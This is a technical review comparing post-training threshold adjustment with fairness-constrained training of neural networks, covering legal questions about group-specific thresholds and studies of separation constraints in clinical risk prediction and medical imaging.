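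The best point on that edge depends on the weight given to each type of error. The point (0.20, 0.50) gives 240 false positives and 150 missed positives, while flagging nobody gives no false positives and 300 missed positives. If both errors have equal weight, the method therefore flags nobody. The point (0.20, 0.50) is best only if a missed positive has between 1.6 and 6.4 times the weight of a false positive.

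A score gives more options than a binary prediction, because each group has a whole ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds can produce any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Each group can therefore have any combination of true and false positive rates between the diagonal and its curve, and separation is possible wherever the groups' regions overlap. The upper edge of the overlap follows the lowest curve at each false positive rate, so the group with the worst predictions there limits the true positive rate for all groups.

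Suppose the best common point is (0.20, 0.60), which is on group B's curve but below group A's. No single threshold puts group A there. But a strict threshold might put it at (0.05, 0.50) and a lenient one at (0.80, 1.00). If a random 20% of group A get the lenient threshold and the rest get the strict one, the rates are

- false positives: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20
- true positives: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.60.

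Members of group A who score between the two thresholds have a 20% chance of being flagged, and the decision is not random for anyone else.

Equal opportunity doesn't need this randomisation if the curves are continuous. One picks the threshold in each group that gives a true positive rate of 0.60 and accepts the resulting false positive rates. Allowing a small gap between groups can also make randomisation unnecessary. Cruz and Hardt use a linear programme to find the best thresholds for any permitted gap, and in their illustration a gap of 0.05 was enough to avoid randomising.

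Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, examine when exact separation is attainable. They argue that a deterministic classifier generally can't achieve it, because it would have to flag exactly the same share of the positives in every group, and likewise for the negatives. With randomisation, one can always derive a useful classifier that satisfies separation, provided that the original predictions are informative within each group. The negative result matters less than it may seem, because few users need a gap of exactly zero, and a deterministic rule can imitate randomisation by using the spare decimal places of a continuous feature, as in the blood-pressure example.

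### Why a good score may be enough

The Bayes-optimal score for a person is the true probability that Y = 1 given their features and group. Hardt and colleagues prove that applying group-specific thresholds, randomised if necessary, to this score gives the best classifier that satisfies separation.

Any rival classifier that satisfies separation can be replaced by one that uses only the ideal score and group, with the same error rates. For each person, the replacement picks a random member of the same group with the same ideal score and uses the rival's decision for that member. This doesn't change the error rates because, within a group, people with the same ideal score are equally likely to be positive, whatever their other features.

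Real scores are approximations. Let d be the most that the approximation changes any group's true or false positive rate, at any threshold. For losses between 0 and 1, the adjusted classifier's expected loss is then at most 2√2 × d above the best possible. If d is 0.02, the excess is at most 0.057.

This result weakens the case for constraining neural networks. A logistic regression with a few features may be far from the ideal score, so training it with a constraint may produce better weights. A flexible network with enough data can come closer, which leaves less to improve. However, nobody can measure d directly, because the ideal score is unknown. A network may also be close to the ideal for a large group and far from it for a small one.

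### Where threshold adjustment fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which adjusting thresholds is much worse than constrained training. Suppose half of all people are positive, and group A contains 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. One yes-or-no feature x equals 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups.

The most accurate classifier ignores x, flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B, and misclassifies 10% of people. Because it gives everyone in a group the same prediction, adjusting its predictions to satisfy separation produces a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss. Yet flagging everyone with x = 1 satisfies separation and misclassifies only 20% of people.

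The problem here is that the classifier throws away its probabilities. The true probabilities of being positive are:

| | x = 1 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group B | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Thresholds of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B flag exactly the people with x = 1. Training that minimises the number of errors, or the hinge loss, can lose the information about x even with unlimited data. The logistic loss preserves it, and most neural-network classifiers use the logistic loss or its multi-class equivalent.

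Tang and Zhang prove that constrained training with all the features is never worse than adjusting yes-or-no predictions afterwards. They note that this doesn't contradict the theorem about ideal scores, because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction.

The other counterexample from Woodworth and colleagues applies even to a loss that preserves probabilities. If a linear model may use only one feature, the best choice is group membership, which predicts the outcome slightly better than x. The model then gives everyone in a group the same score, so adjustment again leaves a constant prediction. Its squared loss is 0.25, whereas a model restricted to x would satisfy separation with a loss of 0.16.

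A large network is not restricted in this way, so the example is mainly a warning about small or sparse models. But heavy regularisation and early stopping also limit what a network learns, and these techniques kept the fairness penalty active in the blond-hair experiment. It is unclear how often they cause this kind of failure in a network.

Woodworth and colleagues combine the two approaches by training on half the data with an approximate separation constraint, then using the other half to correct the predictions. They prove that no procedure can make much better use of the same amount of data, but the training step is computationally intractable in the worst case.

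### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur on real data. They argue that two mistakes made earlier comparisons unfair to threshold adjustment. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds until the gap was zero, while the competing methods left some gap and kept more accuracy. The competing methods also often started from a better model.

Their remedy for the second mistake is "unprocessing". Suppose a constrained model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a separation gap of 0.05. Unprocessing keeps its scores but chooses group-specific thresholds to maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap. This might raise accuracy to 0.82 and the gap to 0.20, which shows how much accuracy the scores allow when the gap is not limited. One can then adjust the thresholds on any model's scores to reach a gap of 0.05 and compare the models' accuracy at that gap.

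Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and one task from a medical expenditure survey covering about 49,000. They combined four kinds of model (gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two methods alter the data before training. The other three are two versions of the reductions method and a constrained form of gradient boosting.

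They trained each of these 20 combinations with 50 random settings. They ran each census task twice, once with four racial groups and once with two, which together with the medical task made 11 sets of 1,000 models. From each set they took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds on validation data for a range of permitted gaps. They then compared the results with all 1,000 models on test data.

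In all 11 sets, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of the gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The intervals were wide for the medical survey, so the evidence there is weaker. With two groups, some census tasks were also too easy to be informative. On two of them, the most accurate model had a gap below 0.01 before any adjustment.

The most accurate model was not always one trained without regard to fairness. In the main experiment, with four groups, it was a gradient-boosting model each time:

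| Census task | How the most accurate model was trained |
|---|---|
| Household income | Ordinary training |
| Health insurance coverage | Ordinary training |
| Commuting time | After removing correlations between race and the other features |
| Employment | After removing correlations between race and the other features |
| Change of address | With the reductions method |

In three of the five tasks, a fairness method produced the best scores. Cruz and Hardt interpret this to mean that such a method helps only by making the scores more accurate, and they suggest that extra computing time may be one reason for the improvement. The reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the basic model, while solving the linear programme for the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

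For household income, unprocessing gave the constrained models accuracies and gaps in the same range as those of the unconstrained models. The constraints had apparently changed who fell above or below the threshold, but little of what the models had learned about those people.

This is strong evidence for tables of census data but much weaker evidence for neural networks. Only 200 of each 1,000 models were neural networks, and none used a penalty or a multiplier updated during gradient descent. The study included no images or text. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting came close to the ideal score on their data, which is the condition under which the theorem favours adjustment.

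Two smaller studies had similar results. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that a correction learned after training gave nearly the same trade-off as adversarial training on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) found that threshold adjustment and the reductions method performed very similarly with logistic regression on artificial data.

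### Thresholds can overfit too

Adjusting thresholds after training doesn't always reduce disparity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard implementation to logistic regression and tree-based models in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. The adjustment reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' selection rates had differed by more than 0.2, but increased it in three cases out of four where they had differed by less than 0.05.

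Narla chose the thresholds on the training data. Setting a minimum group size or choosing the thresholds on held-out data turned each of the five failures with large initial gaps into an improvement.

Held-out data is even more important for a large network. If the network classifies every training example correctly, each group's ROC curve on the training data is perfect, so we can't use those data to choose thresholds for new people. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that enforces fairness on validation data for this reason. The toolkit handles images and text as well as tables. But the held-out data must include enough people from the smallest cell, or the thresholds will fit sampling noise.

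### The group at decision time

The main objection to group-specific thresholds is that they require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Often the group is not on record, and even where it is, using it may be illegal.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (harm to a group from an apparently neutral practice). A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-specific thresholds in a hiring test seem to violate this ban. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, point out that the ban applies even when the aim is affirmative action. Disparate treatment doctrine also applies to education and housing. EU law allows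 more room for correcting indirect discrimination.

The legal scholars whom Lohaus and colleagues discuss disagree about whether constrained training is safer. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building non-discrimination into the design of an algorithm is safer than altering scores afterwards. Bent replied that using racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the data are used only in training. Hellman was more permissive, arguing that even using the protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be acceptable, because disparate treatment depends on intent.

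### Networks that work out the group for themselves

Lohaus and colleagues add an empirical argument that a constrained network may treat the groups differently even if it never receives the protected attribute as an input. They trained image networks on CelebA with a penalty on the gap in selection rates, trying 12 penalty weights for each of 72 pairs of target and protected attribute, such as smiling and youth. They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict the protected attribute from each network's last-layer features.

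In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict whether a photograph was labelled "attractive", the penalty raised the accuracy of predicting sex by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. This makes sense, because the network can equalise selection rates by raising scores in one group and lowering them in the other, which requires it to tell the groups apart.

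To show what the networks were doing, Lohaus and colleagues built one that adjusts thresholds openly. It has two outputs, f for the task and g for the group, where g is close to 0 or 1. The final score is

F = f + a₁g + a₂,

and the network flags people with F above zero. The threshold on f is therefore −a₂ for one inferred group and −(a₁ + a₂) for the other. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last-layer features, so one can merge them into a single output. The result has the same architecture as an ordinary network and doesn't need the protected attribute at decision time.

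The researchers could choose a₁ and a₂ to match a penalised network's decisions about as closely as the same network retrained from a different random start did. They then changed g to the typical value for the other sex. This reversed up to 30% of decisions for the fairest networks on the "attractive" task, whereas retraining alone changed about 7%. It changed few decisions on the smiling task, where the penalty had only narrowed the gap from 0.15 to 0.10.

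Lohaus and colleagues conclude that using such networks can count as disparate treatment, since courts also consider systematic behaviour and the use of proxies. This is a legal argument by computer scientists, not a court ruling, but it undermines the assumption that leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs is enough to avoid disparate treatment.

### Does this apply to separation?

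The experiments tested only equal selection rates, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something similar under separation. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best classifier that doesn't receive the protected attribute, for several fairness criteria including equalised odds. This classifier depends on the probability that a person belongs to each group, given their features.

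The simplest case is equal opportunity with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. For a person with given features, let η be the probability of being positive, and let q be the probability of belonging to group A if positive. With a multiplier λ on TPR(A) − TPR(B), flagging this person rather than clearing them changes the Lagrangian in proportion to

1 − 2η + λη × [q/p(A,1) − (1 − q)/p(B,1)],

where p(A,1) and p(B,1) are the shares of the population who are positives in each group. The best classifier flags the person if this is negative. Suppose both shares are 0.2 and λ = 0.05, because group A's true positive rate would otherwise be too high. The threshold for η is then 0.57 for someone who is certainly in group A, 0.50 if q is one half, and 0.44 for someone who is certainly in group B.

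The best classifier without the attribute still adjusts its threshold by group, but only as far as the other features reveal the group. If those features reveal nothing about the group among people with the same outcome, however, every classifier that uses only them already satisfies separation. A network that violates separation without using the attribute must therefore be using features that reveal something about the group, and the most accurate correction uses that information too.

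This describes the best possible classifier, and a trained network may not come close to it. Lohaus and colleagues did not measure what networks encode under a separation constraint. They think criteria based on error rates may fare better in law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion test, the Supreme Court showed no concern about using race to check that the test worked equally well for every group. Kroll and colleagues took this as a sign that such use was legitimate.

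### Evidence from images and text

On images, comparisons between the two approaches have gone both ways. Lohaus and colleagues set targets for reducing the gap in selection rates on eight CelebA tasks:

| Method | Halved the gap | Cut the gap by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | 5 of 8 tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Group thresholds, attribute known | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Two outputs, attribute inferred | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

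When the penalty reached the target, it was usually about as accurate as the other two methods. But it was hard to control, because each penalty weight required training a new network, and even the largest weight often failed to reach the target. A method that adjusts the multiplier during training might have reached more of the targets.

Two experiments described earlier support intervening in training. The fairness layer for smile detection and MinDiff with early stopping in the blond-hair task both produced more accurate networks than corrections made only after training did, although early stopping may account for some of MinDiff's advantage.

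These results are compatible with the theorem if the networks' scores were far from ideal. Changing a threshold doesn't change the order in which a model ranks people within a group. If a network ranks blond men badly because its training data included so few of them, no choice of threshold will fix the ranking. Further training might, but so might better data or ordinary retraining, so a poor ranking alone doesn't justify a fairness constraint.

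Zhang and colleagues developed a training method and an adjustment method from the same theory, and neither needs the protected attribute at decision time. The adjustment method trains an extra model to estimate group membership from the features and the outcome, and errors in that model can reduce accuracy and widen the fairness gap. They tested both methods on CelebA with an image network, but compared each only with methods of the same type. On two tabular datasets, they also combined the two by training with the constraint and then adjusting. The combination generally performed between the two methods used separately.

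Direct comparisons on text are harder to find. The theorem applies to both text and tabular data, but researchers have to check for each task whether a language model's scores are close enough to ideal for every group.

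## What have fairness-constrained networks achieved in medical prediction?

In medicine, a gap in true positive rates means that a model misses ill patients more often in one group than in another, while a gap in false positive rates means that a larger share of healthy patients in one group get unnecessary tests or treatment. Clinical researchers often don't check for either. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported any fairness measure. Several research groups have nevertheless trained neural networks to satisfy separation on hospital records, blood tests and medical images.

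### Training against an adversary

Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, predicted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary heart disease. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins. The data came from 250,509 Stanford patients, 1.35% of whom had one of these events during an average follow-up of 2.9 years.

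The method trains two feedforward networks. The classifier turns a patient's medical history into a risk score. The adversary receives that score and the true outcome, and learns to guess the patient's group. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the adversary to reduce L_adv, its loss in guessing the group.
2. Update the classifier to reduce L − λL_adv, where L is the classifier's own prediction loss.

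The second step rewards the classifier for scores that make the adversary's predictions less accurate. Suppose half of the patients who had an event are men. An adversary given only the outcome does best by giving each of these patients a 50% chance of being a man, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If 80% of the high scorers among them are men and 80% of the low scorers are women, the adversary can use the score to cut its loss to 0.50. The classifier can remove this advantage completely only by making these patients' scores independent of sex.

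The lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(G | Y) − I(R; G | Y). H(G | Y) is the uncertainty about the group given the outcome, and it depends only on the data. I(R; G | Y) is the mutual information between score and group given the outcome, and it is zero exactly when the score satisfies separation. Against an ideal adversary, the classifier therefore minimises L + λI(R; G | Y), up to a constant. A real adversary has a higher loss than the ideal one, so its loss understates how much the scores reveal about the group.

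The adversary needs the outcome as an input. Otherwise, training would push the network's scores towards independence from age, which would require patients over 75, 4% of whom had an event, to have the same distribution of scores as patients aged 40 to 55, 0.6% of whom did.

Pfohl and colleagues trained one network without an adversary and one with an adversary for each protected attribute. The table shows the change from ordinary to adversarial training. Variation is the standard deviation of the groups' error rates divided by their mean, at a threshold of 0.075. Score distance is the average earth mover's distance between groups.

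| | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in false negative rate | 0.267 → 0.044 | 0.118 → 0.007 | 0.347 → 0.043 |
| Variation in false positive rate | 0.451 → 0.563 | 0.477 → 0.231 | 0.927 → 0.522 |
| Score distance, patients with an event | 0.026 → 0.009 | 0.014 → 0.003 | 0.036 → 0.019 |
| Score distance, patients without an event | 0.009 → 0.001 | 0.011 → 0.001 | 0.028 → 0.002 |
| AUC, all patients | 0.773 → 0.742 | 0.773 → 0.743 | 0.773 → 0.694 |

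The groups' scores clearly became more alike, but the error rates are harder to judge. Pfohl and colleagues describe false positive and false negative rates as much less variable, although the variation in false positive rates by race went up. They also don't give the rates themselves. The threshold is more than five times the average risk, so a network that lowers most scores will miss nearly every case in every group. For example, false negative rates of 0.96 and 0.98 have a variation of only 0.01, compared with 0.14 for rates of 0.60 and 0.80. Some of the improvement may therefore come from missing more patients in all groups.

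Most groups lost accuracy. The AUC for Black patients fell from 0.785 to 0.740. Among racial groups, only Hispanic patients and those recorded as "Other" gained, each by less than 0.01. Race was a problem partly because a sixth category held 30,300 patients whose race was unknown and who had unusually few events. The adversary mainly moved this category's scores towards those of the other five groups and disturbed the alignment among those five.

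The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved slightly from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138. Pfohl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better calibration. But predicting a 1.35% risk for every patient would score about 0.0133, so a low Brier score on these data is not evidence that a model is useful.

The size of the losses also depends on how they chose the final networks. Among networks with an AUC above 0.7 on validation data, they took the one with the most similar score distributions, so they accepted a large loss of accuracy for a small improvement in fairness.

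### Twenty-five comparisons

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested whether such losses are typical. They again used feedforward networks, on three databases:

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARR, Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
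| Optum, US insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care for over 3 days, over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

The experiments covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, with six penalties tried at ten weights for each combination. Each penalty targeted independence, equal opportunity or separation, and compared either the groups' mean scores or, using maximum mean discrepancy, their whole score distributions.

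Without a penalty, the networks were well calibrated but ranked patients much better in some groups than in others. For readmission at Stanford, the AUC was 0.80 for patients recorded as "Other", 0.78 for Asian, 0.77 for Hispanic, 0.71 for white and 0.66 for Black patients. Predicted risks were within one percentage point of actual rates, on average, in all five groups.

The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted. But with few exceptions, increasing the weight on a separation or equal-opportunity penalty steadily worsened predictions for every group, including the group with the worst initial predictions. Calibration within groups generally worsened too.

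Some loss is unavoidable if the whole score has to satisfy separation, because every group must then have the same ROC curve. If the network can't raise the AUC for Black patients above 0.66, it has to lower everyone else's. That doesn't explain why predictions for Black patients also got worse. They probably did because the easiest way to make score distributions match is to move all the scores closer together, and a constant score incurs no penalty.

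Independence penalties had more varied effects and sometimes helped. At one penalty weight, the AUC for predicting readmission among Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69. In another case, a penalty for equal opportunity between the sexes widened the gap it was meant to close, from 0.0056 to 0.0069. But the gap was already tiny, and only about 1,000 patients in the test set were readmitted, so the increase may be noise.

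Four features of the design may have made the penalties look worse than they need be, or made the gaps hard to compare:

- The networks kept the architecture and learning rate that had worked best without a penalty.
- The penalties were fixed weights rather than constraints. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method, such as the proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter and colleagues, might have had lower costs.
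- The penalties compared scores at all levels of risk, including levels at which no doctor would make a decision.
- The measures compared each group with the whole population. White patients make up 54% of the Stanford data, so their scores can never look very different from the average.

Even so, the pattern held across three very different databases, which makes it the best evidence available about penalties on hospital records.

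### Do equal error rates help patients?

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) set out a case for separation in medicine. If the harm of a missed case is the same for every patient, and so is the harm of a false alarm, then equal error rates give patients with the same outcome the same expected benefit, whatever their group. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not account for limits on how many patients a hospital can treat, differences in how well the treatment works, or outcomes that past discrimination has distorted.

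A year later, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah emphasised these problems much more. A fairness constraint changes a model's outputs but does not correct unequal access to care or biased records, and they argue that it may "actively work against" health equity. They recommend involving patients in designing a model and accepting that the right decision is sometimes not to use one.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, turned from error rates to what decisions achieve. For a threshold t and n patients, net benefit is

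(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At a treatment threshold t, the harm of an unnecessary treatment is t / (1 − t) times the benefit of a necessary one. This ratio is 0.081 at a threshold of 7.5%, so preventing one missed case is worth about 12 unnecessary prescriptions.

If risk scores are calibrated and this exchange rate is right for everyone, treating all patients whose risk is above 7.5% gives the highest net benefit in every group. Suppose that equalising error rates means treating patients in group A at a risk of 5% or more and patients in group B at 11% or more. A patient in group A with a risk of 6% gets a statin, for an expected net benefit of 0.06 − 0.94 × 0.081 = −0.016. A patient in group B with a risk of 10% is not treated and loses an expected net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × 0.081 = 0.027. Both groups are worse off than with a single threshold.

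*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how Pfohl and colleagues compared fairness-aware training, which targets the worst-off group, with ordinary training followed by a choice of thresholds. They advised against the fairness-aware training, which they found does not typically "improve model performance or confer greater net benefit". Their conclusion holds only if the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group and doctors can choose the threshold freely.

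*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers a hospital that has too few beds or staff and must set its threshold above the clinically best one. Using a single higher threshold for everyone may then give the largest total benefit, while setting the worst-served group's threshold closer to the clinically best one would help that group more. This trade-off concerns how benefit is distributed between groups, not whether their error rates are equal.

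Net benefit, like an error rate, changes in steps, so gradient descent needs a surrogate for it. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, use a smooth approximation to train models directly for net benefit.

### Screening for COVID-19

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training at hospitals that had contributed no training data. Their feedforward network used blood tests and vital signs to predict which emergency patients had COVID-19. They trained it on data from Oxford and tested it on later Oxford patients and on patients from three other NHS hospital trusts, in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire.

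As in the cardiovascular study, the adversary predicted ethnicity from the score and the true outcome. The classifier's objective had an extra term, L/L_adv, which is largest when the adversary predicts ethnicity accurately. This term strengthens the push towards separation early in training.

The adversary reduced differences in missed cases between ethnic groups mainly at Oxford, where the standard deviation of the true positive rate fell from 0.039 to 0.022. At each of the other three trusts it fell by only 0.001, from 0.049, 0.099 and 0.096. The spread of false positive rates narrowed from 0.051 to 0.039 in Birmingham and from 0.104 to 0.097 in Bedfordshire, but didn't change in Portsmouth. The AUC fell only slightly, by at most 0.010.

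In *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) tried reinforcement learning instead. The network classifies one patient at a time as positive or negative for COVID-19 and receives a reward or a punishment. The reward for a correct answer is larger if the patient belongs to a rare ethnic group, and the punishment for a wrong answer is larger if the patient has COVID-19, the rarer outcome. This gives small groups more influence on training, but the reward does not compare error rates between groups.

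The table shows the results at the three outside trusts. Spread is again the standard deviation across ethnic groups.

| Trust and training method | Spread of TPR | Spread of FPR | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, ordinary | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.890 | 0.369 | 0.875 |
| Portsmouth, adversarial | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.879 | 0.405 | 0.865 |
| Portsmouth, reinforcement learning | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.876 | 0.488 | 0.834 |
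| Birmingham, ordinary | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.873 | 0.333 | 0.868 |
| Birmingham, adversarial | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.867 | 0.363 | 0.865 |
| Birmingham, reinforcement learning | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.879 | 0.426 | 0.849 |
| Bedfordshire, ordinary | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.870 | 0.197 | 0.912 |
| Bedfordshire, adversarial | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.877 | 0.221 | 0.912 |
| Bedfordshire, reinforcement learning | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.935 | 0.309 | 0.923 |

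Reinforcement learning narrowed the spread of true positive rates at all three trusts, but it wrongly flagged 93 to 119 more of every 1,000 patients without COVID-19 than ordinary training did. In Portsmouth it also caught slightly fewer real cases. The AUC only partly reflects these additional errors.

These spreads are unreliable because the smallest groups contain so few patients. The first study's Bedfordshire data included 71 South Asian and 36 Black patients. If the infection rate was the same in every group, about nine of the South Asian patients and four of the Black patients had COVID-19, so a single patient could change the true positive rate for Black patients by 25 percentage points. A spread below 0.001 in a sample this small must be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues report highly significant differences between the methods, but they tested for differences in accuracy,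 not fairness.

They also predicted whether intensive-care patients would be discharged, using a much larger American database. On this data, reinforcement learning narrowed the spread of false positive rates from 0.037 to 0.022 but left the spread of true positive rates almost unchanged, at 0.032 compared with 0.033. The AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.829.

### Medical images

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) used tens of thousands of test images, compared with 234 in the chest X-ray experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues. They trained a deep image network on two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease. Four of their methods aimed at separation: an adversary, a penalty on mean scores, a penalty on whole score distributions, and an augmented Lagrangian.

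When weighted heavily enough, the adversary and both penalties closed the gaps in true and false positive rates between ethnic groups by making predictions worse for every group, with large falls in AUC and much poorer calibration. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the weight that gave the worst-served group the highest AUC, the weight was small and the gaps remained. No method, including the augmented Lagrangian, did better for the worst-served group than ordinary training on data with equal numbers from each group. This partly answers whether constraints would avoid the losses that penalties cause.

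The labels are another reason for caution, because a program extracted them from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist who checked 1,200 reports labelled as showing no disease agreed with only 64% of the labels, and agreed least often for patients over 80. The networks also performed worst for older patients. Error rates that are equal when measured against such labels could be unequal in reality.

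In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) widened the comparison to ten datasets, including skin photographs, eye scans and brain scans. They trained over 7,000 networks, using ordinary training and a range of alternatives. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training at improving the worst-served group's AUC, narrowing the AUC gap or raising the overall AUC.

This is weaker evidence against separation constraints than it may seem. Judging by their descriptions, only one of the methods aligns the groups separately for each outcome, as separation requires. The main fairness measure was the difference in AUC, not in error rates. Some datasets were also very small (one had 110 brain scans and another had 308 lung scans), and finding no significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

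The most useful finding of Zong and colleagues is that choosing the version of a network with the best AUC for the worst-served group, instead of the best overall AUC, significantly helped that group without significantly lowering the overall AUC. This takes almost no extra work, because anyone who trains a network already has to choose among many versions of it. *FairMedFM* (2024) provides a similar benchmark for 20 foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

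### Does fairness carry over to new hospitals?

Networks often perform worse in hospitals that supplied no training data. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly identifies as healthy, fell by up to 24% at outside sites. If specificity falls more for one group of patients than for another, a model that had equal specificity for both groups at the training hospitals can have unequal specificity elsewhere.

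Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied 3,456 deep networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. They measured the error that would delay treatment. For an enlarged heart, a build-up of fluid or a collapsed lung, this is a false negative. For the label "No Finding", it is a false positive, because the network has declared an ill patient healthy. Their fairness criterion was therefore equal opportunity, which they chose as one part of separation.

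Ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. In detecting an enlarged heart, the false negative rate differed by 20 points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. Two methods closed this gap on new patients from the same hospital while keeping a similar AUC. One gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. The other, called DANN, uses an adversary that predicts the group from the network's internal features rather than from its score.

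For "No Finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. They also had lower average precision, which summarises the share of flagged patients who are true positives across thresholds.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were reliably more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. They calculated the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and attribute. It was 0.98 for fluid and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, where the fairest networks in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three more were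 weak.

A network trained on the CheXpert data from California had almost equal false positive rates for men and women on the "No Finding" label when tested on Californian X-rays. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness constraint on the Californian data couldn't have prevented this, because there was almost no gap there to correct.

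Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network for use at other sites. Among networks with a good AUC, picking the one whose internal features encoded the least information about the patient's group worked better than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. Of the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gaps at outside sites. A plausible explanation is that networks that encode a patient's age or race can use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and the shortcut stops working where the link between group and disease is different.

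The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the evidence. The comparison covered only 42 settings, and no rank test on so few results could produce a p-value that small, so the test must have treated 1,000 random resamples as separate observations. The settings also share datasets and tasks, so they are not independent of each other. The finding should be tested at other hospitals before anyone relies on it.

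It also seems to conflict with the results of Lohaus and colleagues, whose penalised networks encoded the protected attribute more strongly as they became fairer. The results differ because the fairness term applies in different places. A penalty on the scores lets the network encode the group and adjust its scores accordingly, while an adversary on the features removes the information needed for that adjustment.

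### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about how much accuracy is lost. Zhang and colleagues found that closing the gaps between groups lowered the AUC considerably, while Yang and colleagues closed gaps with almost no loss of AUC, using the same type of network and largely the same X-rays. However, the two studies closed different gaps. Zhang and colleagues matched the groups' scores within each outcome, as did the hospital-record studies. This forces the groups towards a common ROC curve, so the network has to rank some patients less well.

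Yang and colleagues needed to match only one error rate at one threshold. Raising the score of every patient under 40 by the same amount is enough to lower that group's false negative rate. The group's AUC stays the same, but its members' predicted risks become too high. This would explain why calibration got worse. It would also explain why Zong and colleagues saw so little benefit from similar methods, since such a shift doesn't change the difference in AUC between groups.

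Results also depend on which model is chosen as the final one. In the cardiovascular study, Pfohl and colleagues chose the network with the most similar score distributions and reported large losses. The COVID-19 adversary barely reduced the AUC, but it also did little to narrow the gap in missed cases at outside hospitals.

The evidence is fairly consistent that training for separation rarely improved predictions for the worst-served group. Balancing the data and choosing better among unconstrained networks did at least as well for that group, with fewer drawbacks.

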